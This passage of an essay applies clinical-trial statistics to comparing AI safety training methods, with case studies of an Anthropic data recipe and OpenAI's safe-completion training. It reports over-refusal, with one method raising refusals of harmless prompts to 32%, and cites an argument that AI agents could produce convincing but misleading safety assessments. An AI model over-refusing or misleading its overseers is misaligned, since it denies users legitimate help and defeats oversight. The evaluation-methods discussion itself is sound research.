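SafeChain did better than no treatment on another set of requests, so it has some use. But on the largest of these models, a new method with a harmful-answer rate of 20% would look like a great success if it were compared only with SafeChain, although that rate is more than twice the untreated model's. Unless the existing method does no harm, beating it doesn't show that a new method works. In the Anthropic project, too, Chen and colleagues also audited the model as it was before training, and found that one of the lowest-ranked methods for reducing deception had made it significantly more deceptive.

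The third group also shows whether a test is hard enough. Suppose the existing method fails in 5% of difficult cases, the new one in 8% and an untreated model in 9%, so the new method is almost useless. If the developer adds nine easy cases, which no model ever fails, for every difficult one, the three rates fall to 0.5%, 0.8% and 0.9%. The new method is now only 0.3 points worse than the existing one, and with 6,000 cases per group it would pass a test that allows a margin of 1 point. The untreated model, only 0.4 points worse than the existing method, would pass too, which shows that the margin is far too wide for this test.

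Careless grading has a similar effect, since it tends to hide differences. This usually hurts the new method in a superiority trial but helps it in a non-inferiority trial, so its supporters have less reason to be careful in the latter. To guard against easy cases, the developer can state the margin as a ratio, for example that the new method may fail at most 1.2 times as often as the existing one. The new method in this example fails 1.6 times as often, however many easy cases the developer adds. The FDA notes that ratios may be more stable than differences when the underlying rate varies.

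### Many small steps down

Suppose a developer accepts a new method if its failure rate is less than 1 point higher than that of the method it replaces. A method that fails in 4% of cases could be replaced by one that fails in almost 5%, and that one by another that fails in almost 6%. After four replacements the failure rate could be close to 8%, even though every new method passed its test. If a model without safety training also fails in 8% of cases, the developer has lost almost all the benefit of safety training. MedDeviceGuide, a website about medical devices, calls this kind of drift across generations of a device "biocreep".

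A method that is a full percentage point worse than the existing one passes a test with a 1-point margin only about one time in 40. A method that is worse by less than the margin passes much more often, especially in a larger trial. For example, if a new method fails in 4.5% of cases and the existing one in 4.0%, the new method has about a 27% chance of passing with 6,000 cases per group and about an 86% chance with 30,000. A larger trial is therefore more likely to reject methods that are worse by more than the margin, but also more likely to pass those that are worse by less.

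The developer can prevent a gradual decline in safety by comparing each new method with the best one it has ever used instead of the latest. It has to test that older method on the current model, because a failure rate from three models ago is weak evidence of how the method would perform now. A safeguard that takes less work is a fixed limit on the failure rate, such as 5% of cases, that applies regardless of the previous method's rate.

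A developer may still decide that four small losses were worth accepting, if each brought a large enough saving. But somebody should then add up the losses and savings and approve the total.

### A fair opponent

A trial should put as much effort into tuning the existing method as the new one. Most training methods have settings, such as how many examples to use and how strongly each one changes the model. Suppose two methods each have an average failure rate of 5% across their possible settings, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the inventors of the new method try 20 combinations of settings and keep the best, they can expect a failure rate of about 3.1%. If they run the existing method once, with ordinary settings, they can expect 5%. The improvement is real, but it comes from tuning, which would have improved the existing method just as much.

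A common compromise is to run the existing method with the settings its inventors published, as Lee and colleagues did. Nobody can then accuse the experimenters of choosing bad settings. But the inventors may have chosen those settings for a different model, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison in which both methods get the same number of tuning attempts. Medical researchers have the same problem with doses. The FDA's guidance on control groups warns that a drug may look less effective only because the trial used too little of it, and suggests testing several doses of both drugs when necessary.

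The two methods should also have equal computing power and data. In a hypothetical case, the existing method uses 10,000 examples and has a 4% failure rate, while the new one uses 50,000 and has a 3% failure rate. If the existing method would have a 2.8% failure rate with 50,000 examples, the developer should keep it and buy more data. Comparing the methods with equal resources shows which idea is better. The developer may also want to compare them with the resources each would use in practice, especially if one can't make use of more data or computing power. Lee and colleagues did something like this when they reported that, on the smallest model, their method was safer than one form of reinforcement learning and took about a seventh of the time.

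The chance to revise ideas also matters. In the Anthropic project, the best methods from AI agents outperformed the best proposals from 28 human safety researchers. However, the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts at each problem, while the humans could not revise their proposals after a test. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

A comparison on safety alone can also favor a new method that makes the model less useful. DirectRefusal, another existing method in Lee and colleagues' study, reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers on StrongReject from 8.3% to 3.2%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 0.8% to 32%. A developer can require a new method to be superior in safety and non-inferior in usefulness, or adjust both methods until the model refuses the same share of harmless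 requests with each and then compare their failure rates.

The choice of cases can favour one method too. According to the FDA's guidance on control groups, a trial is biased towards the new drug if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. A test set of jailbreaks that beat the existing filter favours a new filter in the same way.

### Replacing or adding

Drug researchers often run add-on trials, in which everyone gets the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo. Such a trial can't justify replacing the standard treatment. A developer choosing between replacing a safety method and adding to it therefore needs a two-by-two design, with four groups: neither method, the old method only, the new method only, and both. The table gives failure rates for three invented pairs of methods.

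| Pair | Neither | Old only | New only | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 5% | 5% | Replace |
| B | 40% | 10% | 25% | 4% | Add |
| C | 40% | 10% | 5% | 12% | Replace |

In pair A, the new method prevents every failure that the old one prevents, so the developer can drop the old one and save its cost. In pair B, the two methods prevent different failures. An add-on trial would show the failure rate falling from 10% to 4%, but the rate would rise to 25% if the developer then dropped the old method. In pair C, the methods interfere with each other, perhaps because one trains the model to explain its refusals and the other trains it to keep them short. An add-on trial would lead the developer to reject the new method, even though it works very well alone.

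A trial that leaves out the last group can't distinguish A from C, and would support replacement in both cases. But a developer that kept using the old method alongside the new one as a precaution would do no harm in A and raise the failure rate from 5% to 12% in C.

The same design can separate the effects of two changes made at the same time. Anthropic could have compared four versions of Mythos 5, one with both the early alignment environments and the penalty for clarifying questions, one with neither, and one with each alone, to see which change affected safety and which made the model more usable.

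Making four versions of a leading model would be very expensive, so a developer would probably have to run such a trial on smaller models or on short branches from one checkpoint. For filters, the design costs almost nothing, because the developer can run both filters on the same recorded attempts and note which of them would have stopped each one. The developer would still need some live testing, because recorded attempts don't show how attackers would have adapted to a different filter.

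### A cheaper recipe for Opus 4.8

A comparison in Anthropic's project raises most of these issues. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 look for training data that would improve the safety of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets.

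An automated audit scored each attempt on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and helping with jailbreaks. The audit tool, Petri, has one AI model stage conversations that tempt another to misbehave. Chen and colleagues report the results as the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

One figure combines the shares for the ten kinds of failure. By that measure, the new recipe closed 65% of the gap, and the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls the recipe "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure.

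The trial left out one of the four groups in a two-by-two design, a model given both treatments. The early checkpoint used as the untreated group had already gone through some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, so the trial doesn't show what the recipe would do without that training. Nor does it show that 2,400 examples can do nearly everything that alignment training does.

The comparison probably favoured the recipe. Sonnet 5 chose its data using the audit that also produced the final score, while Anthropic's production training has to prevent many failures that the audit doesn't cover, such as political bias. On the other hand, Sonnet 5 could change only the data, not the training method, and had just 60 hours. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they caution that the result doesn't directly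 apply to alignment overall.

The efficiency figure also lacks a fair baseline. Production training may close most of the gap early and use the rest of its data on rare problems. Anthropic could test this by training the same checkpoint on 2,400 random examples from its production data, and on larger random samples. If the random 2,400 closed 60% of the gap, Sonnet 5's recipe would be only slightly better than the old recipe with less data.

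Even if the two figures were exact and the audit covered everything that mattered, whether the recipe could replace production training would depend on how far it may fall short of the existing method. Under the rule the FDA used for reteplase, the recipe would have to preserve half of the existing method's benefit, and it would pass easily because it preserves 65 of 72 points, or about 90%. But production training leaves 28% of the gap open and the recipe leaves 35%, so the remaining problem is a quarter larger, and this comparison matters more to people harmed by the remaining failures.

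A better way to set the margin is to work out how much harm each point represents. For example, if the full gap corresponds to 1,000 serious failures a month, failures fall in proportion as the score rises, and the model will be in use for ten months, each point of the gap represents 100 failures over that time. If the recipe saves $6 million and an average failure does $2,000 of harm, a point costs $200,000 and the saving would justify a margin of up to 30 points. If an average failure does $20,000 of harm, a point costs $2 million and the margin should be 3 points. The recipe is 7 points worse, so it would pass only in the first case.

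With real figures, the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, would have to be below the margin. The developer would also have to count disasters separately, because the average harm could hide a few of them.

The FDA accepts that a larger margin may be justified if a drug has another important advantage. It also quotes a 1995 US government statement that a new therapy must be as effective as the approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening, or if it is contagious and has serious consequences for others. Failures of an AI safety method often harm people who never chose to use the model, while most of the savings go to the company. That is a reason for a small margin unless the company spends the savings on other protections.

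Extra caution is warranted when an AI system finds the recipe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could unintentionally produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard for people to check. Chen and colleagues reply that their agents worked on failures that tests can measure. This answers the objection to the score itself, but not to the claim that a model with that score is safe enough without the rest of its training.

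For a model that will be released, testing the missing fourth group, which would get both production training and the recipe, would be more useful than arguing about the margin. Adding the recipe's 2,400 examples to production training would require very little extra training. If the combined model closed significantly more than 72% of the gap on a fresh audit and remained as useful, Anthropic could adopt the recipe without losing anything. The recipe alone might be good enough for a research model that stays inside the company, where a failure would usually do less harm and the time saved could matter more.

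## Designing a controlled trial of a training method

A controlled trial of a training method compares models trained with the method to models trained without it, keeping all other conditions the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines drawn from fields such as medicine, psychology and economics. They cover randomised trials in which researchers give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others and measure how each group does. A developer comparing safety methods assigns training runs instead of people, so it can ignore advice on matters such as participants' experience with AI. Most of the advice on planning, grading and reporting still applies, although nobody has tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies.

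### Fixing the question in advance

A trial should start with a question that specifies the model, the two methods, the measure and the difference that would matter. For example, a developer might ask whether training its current checkpoint with method B instead of method A lowers the share of harmful answers to 10,000 chosen prompts by at least 1 percentage point. That share is then the main outcome, and the developer judges the trial by it regardless of the other results.

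A team that has not chosen a main outcome can measure ten things and report only the one that improved. If the new method has no effect and the ten measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Preregistration means recording the question, the main outcome, the number of runs and the planned analysis before anyone sees the results. The guidelines recommend a public registry. A company that wants to keep its plans secret could give a dated copy to an outside auditor instead. If the team has to change a measure during the trial, under the guidelines it should report both the original and revised analyses.

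The developer should also list possible harms in advance and test for them in the same way in both groups. A new safety method might make the model do less thorough work, refuse more legitimate requests, or reveal less of its reasoning in its chain of thought. If the developer looks for these harms only after somebody complains, it will probably look only in the models trained with the new method.

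### What the developer assigns

The sample size in a trial of a training method is the number of training runs, not the number of prompts. If a developer trains one model with each method and asks both models 10,000 questions, it learns a lot about those two models but little about the methods. A school would have the same problem if it taught one pupil the new way and another the old way, then gave both a very long exam.

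Two runs of the same method produce different models because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters for safety. They took 75 models with 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They tested all 150 resulting models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

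Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The new models agreed with the original and each other only slightly better than models with different seeds did, because tiny differences in how processors carry out calculations add up.

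Using the same seeds in both groups therefore isn't enough to make them comparable. A developer should take several checkpoints and train one copy of each checkpoint with each method, so that a checkpoint's quirks affect both groups. In Chang and colleagues' data, differences between pretraining runs accounted for 32% of the variance in how often models failed, and differences between safety-training runs accounted for 19%. The rest came from the choice of data. If a checkpoint's quirks change the failure rate equally under both methods, pairing removes the 32% due to pretraining but not the 19% due to safety training, so the trial needs well under half as many runs.

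### Keeping everything else the same

Both groups should start from the same checkpoints, receive the same amount of training and be tested under the same conditions. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write shorter and plainer answers. In one test, the model answered ambiguous questions about social groups, to which the right answer was "unknown". After training, it picked a definite answer about 0.8 points more often.

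Any further training might have caused the shift towards definite answers, so Han trained a comparison group on the same 519 prompts with the same settings, changing only the text of the answers. These models picked a definite answer about 1.5 points less often than the original model. The shift therefore came from what the training answers said.

A developer should test both groups at the same temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, and preferably at the one its customers will get. It should also collect several answers to each prompt, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to refuse changed between repeats 7.8% of the time on average at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

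Researchers also have to check that each answer came from the right model. Han's software did this automatically for the questions about social groups, but for another test, on investment advice, it recorded only the intended model. Han claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the check covered both tests, but has corrected this and now reports the investment results as unverified.

### Graders who do not know which method they are grading

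To keep graders from favouring either method, the guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and using graders who have no other part in the study. They also recommend measuring agreement between graders and setting a minimum level for it beforehand.

Chang and colleagues had two members of their team label 1,200 answers separately, without knowing which model had written an answer or how the automatic grader had scored it. Agreement between the two labelers was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements before comparing their labels with the grader's. The grader had missed many refusals. It put the average rate at which models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts at 52.8%, but a separate audit of its labels reduced that to 27.8%.

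An automatic grader can bias a trial if it misses more failures in one group than in the other. Han used two programs to detect whether answers about investments contained the recommended warnings, and their agreement score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, depending on which model wrote the answers. Suppose two methods both fail in 5% of cases, but the new one makes answers shorter. If the grader misses 10% of failures in long answers and 40% in short ones, it will report a failure rate of 4.5% for the old method and 3.0% for the new one. The developer should therefore compare the automatic grader with human graders separately for each group.

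Blinding can't be perfect when the methods produce recognisable styles. A grader who sees a flat refusal next to a friendly explanation may guess which method produced each one. Graders from outside the company, who don't know which method is new, have less reason to favour either.

### How many runs

Suppose a model trained with the existing method fails on 4% of 10,000 prompts, and one trained with the new method fails on 3% of another 10,000. The difference is about 3.8 standard errors, so it looks decisive. But this calculation allows only for luck in the prompts. The variance of the difference between the groups, which is the square of its standard error, is really

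2(s²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)),

where k is the number of runs per group, m is the number of prompts per run, p is the failure rate (here about 3.5%, the average of the two) and s is the spread between runs. The spread is the standard deviation of the true failure rates of models trained in the same way. With one run per group and a spread of 1 percentage point, the variance is

2(0.01² + 0.035 × 0.965/10,000) ≈ 0.000207.

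The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 1.4 points, so the 1-point difference is only about 0.7 standard errors. More prompts would reduce only the second term of the variance, so even with unlimited prompts the difference would still be about 0.7 standard errors.

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power to detect a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

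k = 15.7 × (s² + p(1 − p)/m)/d²

runs per group. The table shows the results for failure rates of 4% and 3% with 10,000 prompts per run.

| Spread between runs (points) | Difference in standard errors, one run per group | Runs per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 63 |

These figures are a run or two too low, because the developer also has to estimate the spread from the runs. If the spread is 1 point, using 1,000 prompts per run instead of 10,000 raises the number of runs needed per group from 16 to about 21. A training run usually costs much more than 9,000 extra prompts, so the developer should normally use plenty of prompts and spend the rest of its budget on runs.

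The human-trial guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI, which would raise the number of runs needed per group from 16 to about 28. That level may suit a published claim that a method works, but a developer that only has to choose between two methods needs far fewer runs. If it picks the method whose group had fewer failures, and the spread is 1 point, it will choose the better method about 76% of the time with one run per group and 89% with three.

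The formula assumes that both groups have the same spread, which may be false. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, with three runs of each. One averaged 69.6% accuracy with a spread of 0.19 points, and the other averaged 67.5% with a spread of 1.08 points. In safety training, a method with a slightly worse average but a much smaller spread might be preferable, because a developer usually trains and releases only one large model.

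### How much runs differ in practice

Chang and colleagues made the most thorough measurements for safety. The standard error of their estimate of a dataset's average failure rate was 3.44 points with one model and 1.99 points with three models from separate pretraining runs. With only one model per dataset, they would have ranked two datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

Most of that spread comes from pretraining. The breakdown of the variance implies a spread of roughly 2 points between repeated safety-training runs on the same base model. However, these were small models that failed on a large share of the prompts, and a method that fails in 4% of cases has less room to vary.

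Other researchers have also found large differences between runs of the same method. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless data with five seeds per setup. In the most extreme case, one seed produced a model that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests, and another produced one that fulfilled 82%. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of an identical safety method whose scores for harmful answers differed by 8 points. Much of that difference could be sampling error, since the tests were very small.

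Results can depend on the random seed even in large models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether training models to write insecure code makes them misbehave more generally. It used two seeds for nearly all of its 12 open models, the largest of which had 671 billion parameters. For three models, including one of the largest, the effect was statistically significant with one seed but not the other.

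The spread can be much smaller, though. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning for coding with three seeds and found a spread in success rate of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. Safety scores may be less stable than coding scores, but these results show that a trial doesn't always need dozens of runs.

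Researchers often don't measure the spread between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data with one run each, and notes that its uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between runs. A single run can be misleading. In one run in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing the training data from 2,000 to 2,348 examples reduced errors by 1 percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The improvement disappeared when the team repeated the training with other seeds.

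### When runs are too expensive to repeat

Repeating the whole training process isn't feasible for most large models. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each taking about 15,000 hours of processor time, and leading models cost far more to train. A developer has several cheaper options.

A trial can repeat only the safety training, starting each run from the same checkpoint. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the last stage of its training this way and points out that the spread in its results doesn't cover the whole training process. The method might work differently on a checkpoint from another pretraining run. This may not matter to a developer that has only one pretrained checkpoint and intends to release a model based on it.

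A developer can also measure the spread between training runs using the existing method alone. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring the same object twice to find out how precise a ruler is. The project repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, and found that results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested. A developer may already have several old runs it can use. If five runs of the existing method have a spread of 0.5 points, a single model trained with the new method would have to beat their average by about 1.5 points for the difference to be significant. This assumes that the new method has the same spread, which a single run can't show.

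Researchers can also do many runs on a small model and one or two on the large one. The small runs show whether the method has a consistent effect, and the large runs show whether the effect is roughly the same size at full scale. The variation between runs may change with model size, though, as it did in the coding experiments.

Collecting more answers from the same model is not a substitute for retraining it. *SHARD* (2026) describes a safety method whose training was too expensive to run repeatedly, so the team instead generated five sets of answers from each of two trained models. The paper says this measures variation between answers and doesn't replace retraining.

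A developer that can afford only one training run per group can still make a narrower claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that one run may be enough for measurements such as a model's speed, but not for a difference between training methods. One run per group is also enough to decide which of two finished models to release, because that decision doesn't depend on other models the developer might have trained. The developer can compare the two models' failure rates on 10,000 prompts, and the comparison is reliable to the extent that the prompts represent real use. Those rates are weak evidence about which method to use on the next model.

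### Analysing the results by run

The analysis should treat each run as one observation. Suppose a developer trains three models with each method and tests each on 10,000 prompts, with these failure rates:

- existing method: 3.2%, 4.1% and 4.7%, an average of 4.0%
- new method: 2.4%, 2.9% and 3.7%, an average of 3.0%

Pooling all the prompts gives the developer 30,000 per group and a 95% confidence interval for the improvement of 0.7 to 1.3 points. Comparing the three averages in one group with the three in the other gives an interval from 0.6 points worse to 2.6 points better, which is the right interval for a claim about the methods.

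Three runs per group can never be very convincing without some assumption about how the results are distributed. If the old and new methods were equally good, all three models in one group would still beat all three in the other 10% of the time by chance. With four per group, a complete split like this would happen about 3% of the time. In Han's experiment, all three models trained on the plainer answers scored on the opposite side of zero from all three in the comparison group, which is suggestive but could still be luck.

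The developer also has to decide in advance how to count failed runs. If a new method makes one training run in four collapse and the developer leaves those runs out, the method will look better than it is. Medical researchers avoid a similar bias by analysing patients in the group they were assigned to, even if some never took the drug. A developer can likewise count every run it started, except those that failed for a reason clearly unrelated to the method, such as a power cut.

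### No failures at all

Sometimes a test finds no failures, and the developer wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model is tested on n cases and never fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A developer that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If it finds one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and it needs about 47,000 cases.

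A method has to be much better than the target to pass such a test reliably. If the true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the target rate, the developer will see at least one failure in 63% of tests with 30,000 cases. If the grader misses a fifth of all failures, the developer needs about 37,500 clean cases.

The cases must also resemble those the model will meet and be independent, which rewordings of a few hundred scenarios are not.

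Thirty thousand clean answers from one model put an upper limit on that model's failure rate, but not on how often the training method produces bad models. To limit that, the developer has to apply the same reasoning to training runs. After three runs that all produced good models, up to 63% of runs could still produce bad ones. After ten good runs, the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. (These figures come from the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for so few runs.) No developer will train 59 leading models to check a safety method, so developers have to test each model before release, even if the method has worked every time so far.

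### Reporting

The human-trial guidelines recommend that researchers report the size of an effect and its confidence interval, every harm they looked for, any departures from the plan and any conflicts of interest. They also suggest stating the main finding in one sentence that names the population, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. For a training method, the sentence might be "In four runs per group from one checkpoint of model X, training with method B instead of A lowered the share of harmful answers by 1.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.1)." This wording makes it clear that the result covers one checkpoint of one model.

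*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles specifically for this field, including registering plans in advance, publishing negative results, matching claims to evidence and having someone independent try to break the result. The requirements grow with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work mainly have to label their guesses as guesses and keep a list of uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures needs independent replication or adversarial testing, and evidence used to justify deployment has to meet all eight principles.

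If a company worries that publishing its tests would help attackers or competitors, Navaie says it can share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or publish it later, as long as it says what it is withholding and why.

Independent checking currently seems to be the weakest point. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is small and was read by one person, and the 95% interval for the share of papers with independent checks goes up to 28%, but the practice is unlikely to be common.

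### OpenAI's change from refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and announced that it had replaced refusal training with safe-completion training. The company published its evidence the same day in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The change is one of the better-documented replacements of a safety method by a leading developer.

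Refusal training judges the request, so its results can depend on the wording. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained in this way, answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance in full, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one grading model scores its safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is

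reward = safety × helpfulness.

Detailed instructions for a crime get a safety score of 0, so their reward is 0 however helpful they are. If a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1. A general explanation that also scores 1 for safety but 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. They trained the matched pair themselves, making both models similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The two had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other training, and only the kind of safety training was meant to differ. The production pair was o3 and the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the matched pair is much better evidence about the training method.

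The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an automatic grader scored four answers from each model to each prompt. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could be innocent or harmful, and about as safe on clearly innocent and clearly malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's safe answers were also more helpful by over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, mostly because it offered safe alternatives instead of a flat refusal. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

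On 620 prompts about biological weapons and other biological dangers, the matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These shares can mislead because each model has a different set of unsafe answers. If an old method gives 100 unsafe answers, 40 of them severe, and a new one gives 50, 30 of them severe, the severe share rises from 40% to 60% even though the number of severe answers falls. For the main set of prompts, Yuan and colleagues also measured severity across all answers, safe and unsafe, and found the same shift towards milder failures.

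Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, shown in random order, without knowing which model wrote which or seeing OpenAI's safety policy. For the matched pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%.

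The study used matched conditions, blinded reviewers and many prompts, and two quite different grading methods gave similar results. It shows that the particular safe-completion model in the matched pair was much more helpful than its counterpart and, on these prompts, about as safe or slightly safer overall. It is less clear whether the method makes models safer in general, because Yuan and colleagues describe only one model of each kind and mention no repeated training runs. Their error bars and significance tests cover variation between answers and reviewers, not between training runs.

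A spread of just over 1 point between runs would make the 3-point difference in human safety ratings statistically insignificant. Chang and colleagues' small models varied more than that, while the 32-billion-parameter coding models varied less. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for its own models. The gain in helpfulness is so large that variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was also slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the extra failures were probably less severe. They broke safety down by three kinds of intent and four categories of harm, so one small decline among the 12 results could easily be chance. Small improvements could be chance too, and the paper doesn't say which result the team had chosen beforehand as the main one. Because malicious requests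 about illegal activity are among those that safety training most needs to stop, this regression should have had a larger, separate test.

OpenAI changed its policy on illegal behaviour at about the same time. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse requests for instructions for wrongdoing, or anything too close to them. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe only if it would meaningfully help someone do harm, so a general overview of how car thieves work is now allowed. Yuan and colleagues don't say which policy the refusal model in the matched pair was trained on. If it was the old one, some of the gain in helpfulness may come from the new policy rather than the training method. The human reviewers' ratings show that the higher safety scores don't depend on OpenAI's definition of a safe answer, but they can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the training.

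OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the public summary, says the new training "substantially improves both safety and helpfulness" and that the company used it in both its reasoning and chat models. For safety, "substantially" describes the production pair better than the matched pair, but the production pair can't show what caused the improvement. The published comparisons cover only reasoning models, so they don't show how well the method works in a model that answers immediately.

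A follow-up trial could answer most of these questions at a fraction of the cost of GPT-5. OpenAI could start from one checkpoint of the smaller model and repeat each kind of safety training, using the new policy for both groups. Detecting a 3-point difference in safety with 80% power would take about four runs per group if the spread between runs were 1 point, and eight or nine if it were 2 points. A third group, given refusal training under the old policy, would show how much of the improvement came from the policy alone.

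## Whether test scores measure safety

OpenAI's comparison of refusal training with safe-completion training measured how graders rated the models' answers. It did not count the crimes people committed with the help of those answers, which would probably have been impossible. Nearly every other trial of a safety method also measures a substitute for harm, and its result is useful only if the substitute tracks the harm.

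### Surrogate outcomes

In medical research, a surrogate outcome is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*). Tumour size, for example, can stand in for how long a cancer patient will live. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. In AI safety, a benchmark score usually stands in for the harm a model would do in use.

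A surrogate is valid for a treatment if the treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the real outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the real outcome is not enough. Suppose that, across 20 AI companies, the models with the best scores on a refusal benchmark cause the fewest incidents, because careful companies do well on the benchmark and also monitor their models closely. One company then trains its model on thousands of questions like those in the benchmark. The model's score rises from 70% to 90%, but it may cause as many incidents as before, because the company's monitoring hasn't changed.

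*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) says a surrogate must correlate strongly with the real outcome and capture the treatment's whole net effect on that outcome, including unintended effects. The second requirement is hard to check, because nobody knows all of a treatment's unintended effects. The statistician Prentice published formal criteria for surrogates in 1989, but a later guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes them as "of limited usefulness in practice". DeMets and colleagues recommend pooling completed trials that measured both outcomes. They cite a review of 24 trials of one class of cancer drugs, in which the effects on tumour size and survival had a correlation of only 0.57.

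A developer with good records could check its benchmarks in the same way. The table shows five hypothetical changes of safety method and two benchmarks.

| Past change | Fall in incidents per million conversations | Rise in score on benchmark X | Rise in score on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | −3 | −2 | 4 |

Benchmark X predicted the effect of all five changes, but five are too few to validate it. Benchmark Y rose after every change, even the last, which made incidents more common, and its correlation with the fall in incidents is exactly zero. These results are a good reason to stop relying on Y.

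A surrogate that has worked for one kind of treatment may fail for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. On average the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but they raised deaths from other causes by 24%, so total deaths went up by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A benchmark that has predicted the effects of refusal training could likewise fail to predict the effects of a method that works differently.

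### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats, which are associated with almost four times the risk of death from heart complications. In the 1980s, three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these heartbeats effectively. The FDA approved them for patients whose irregular heartbeats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths.

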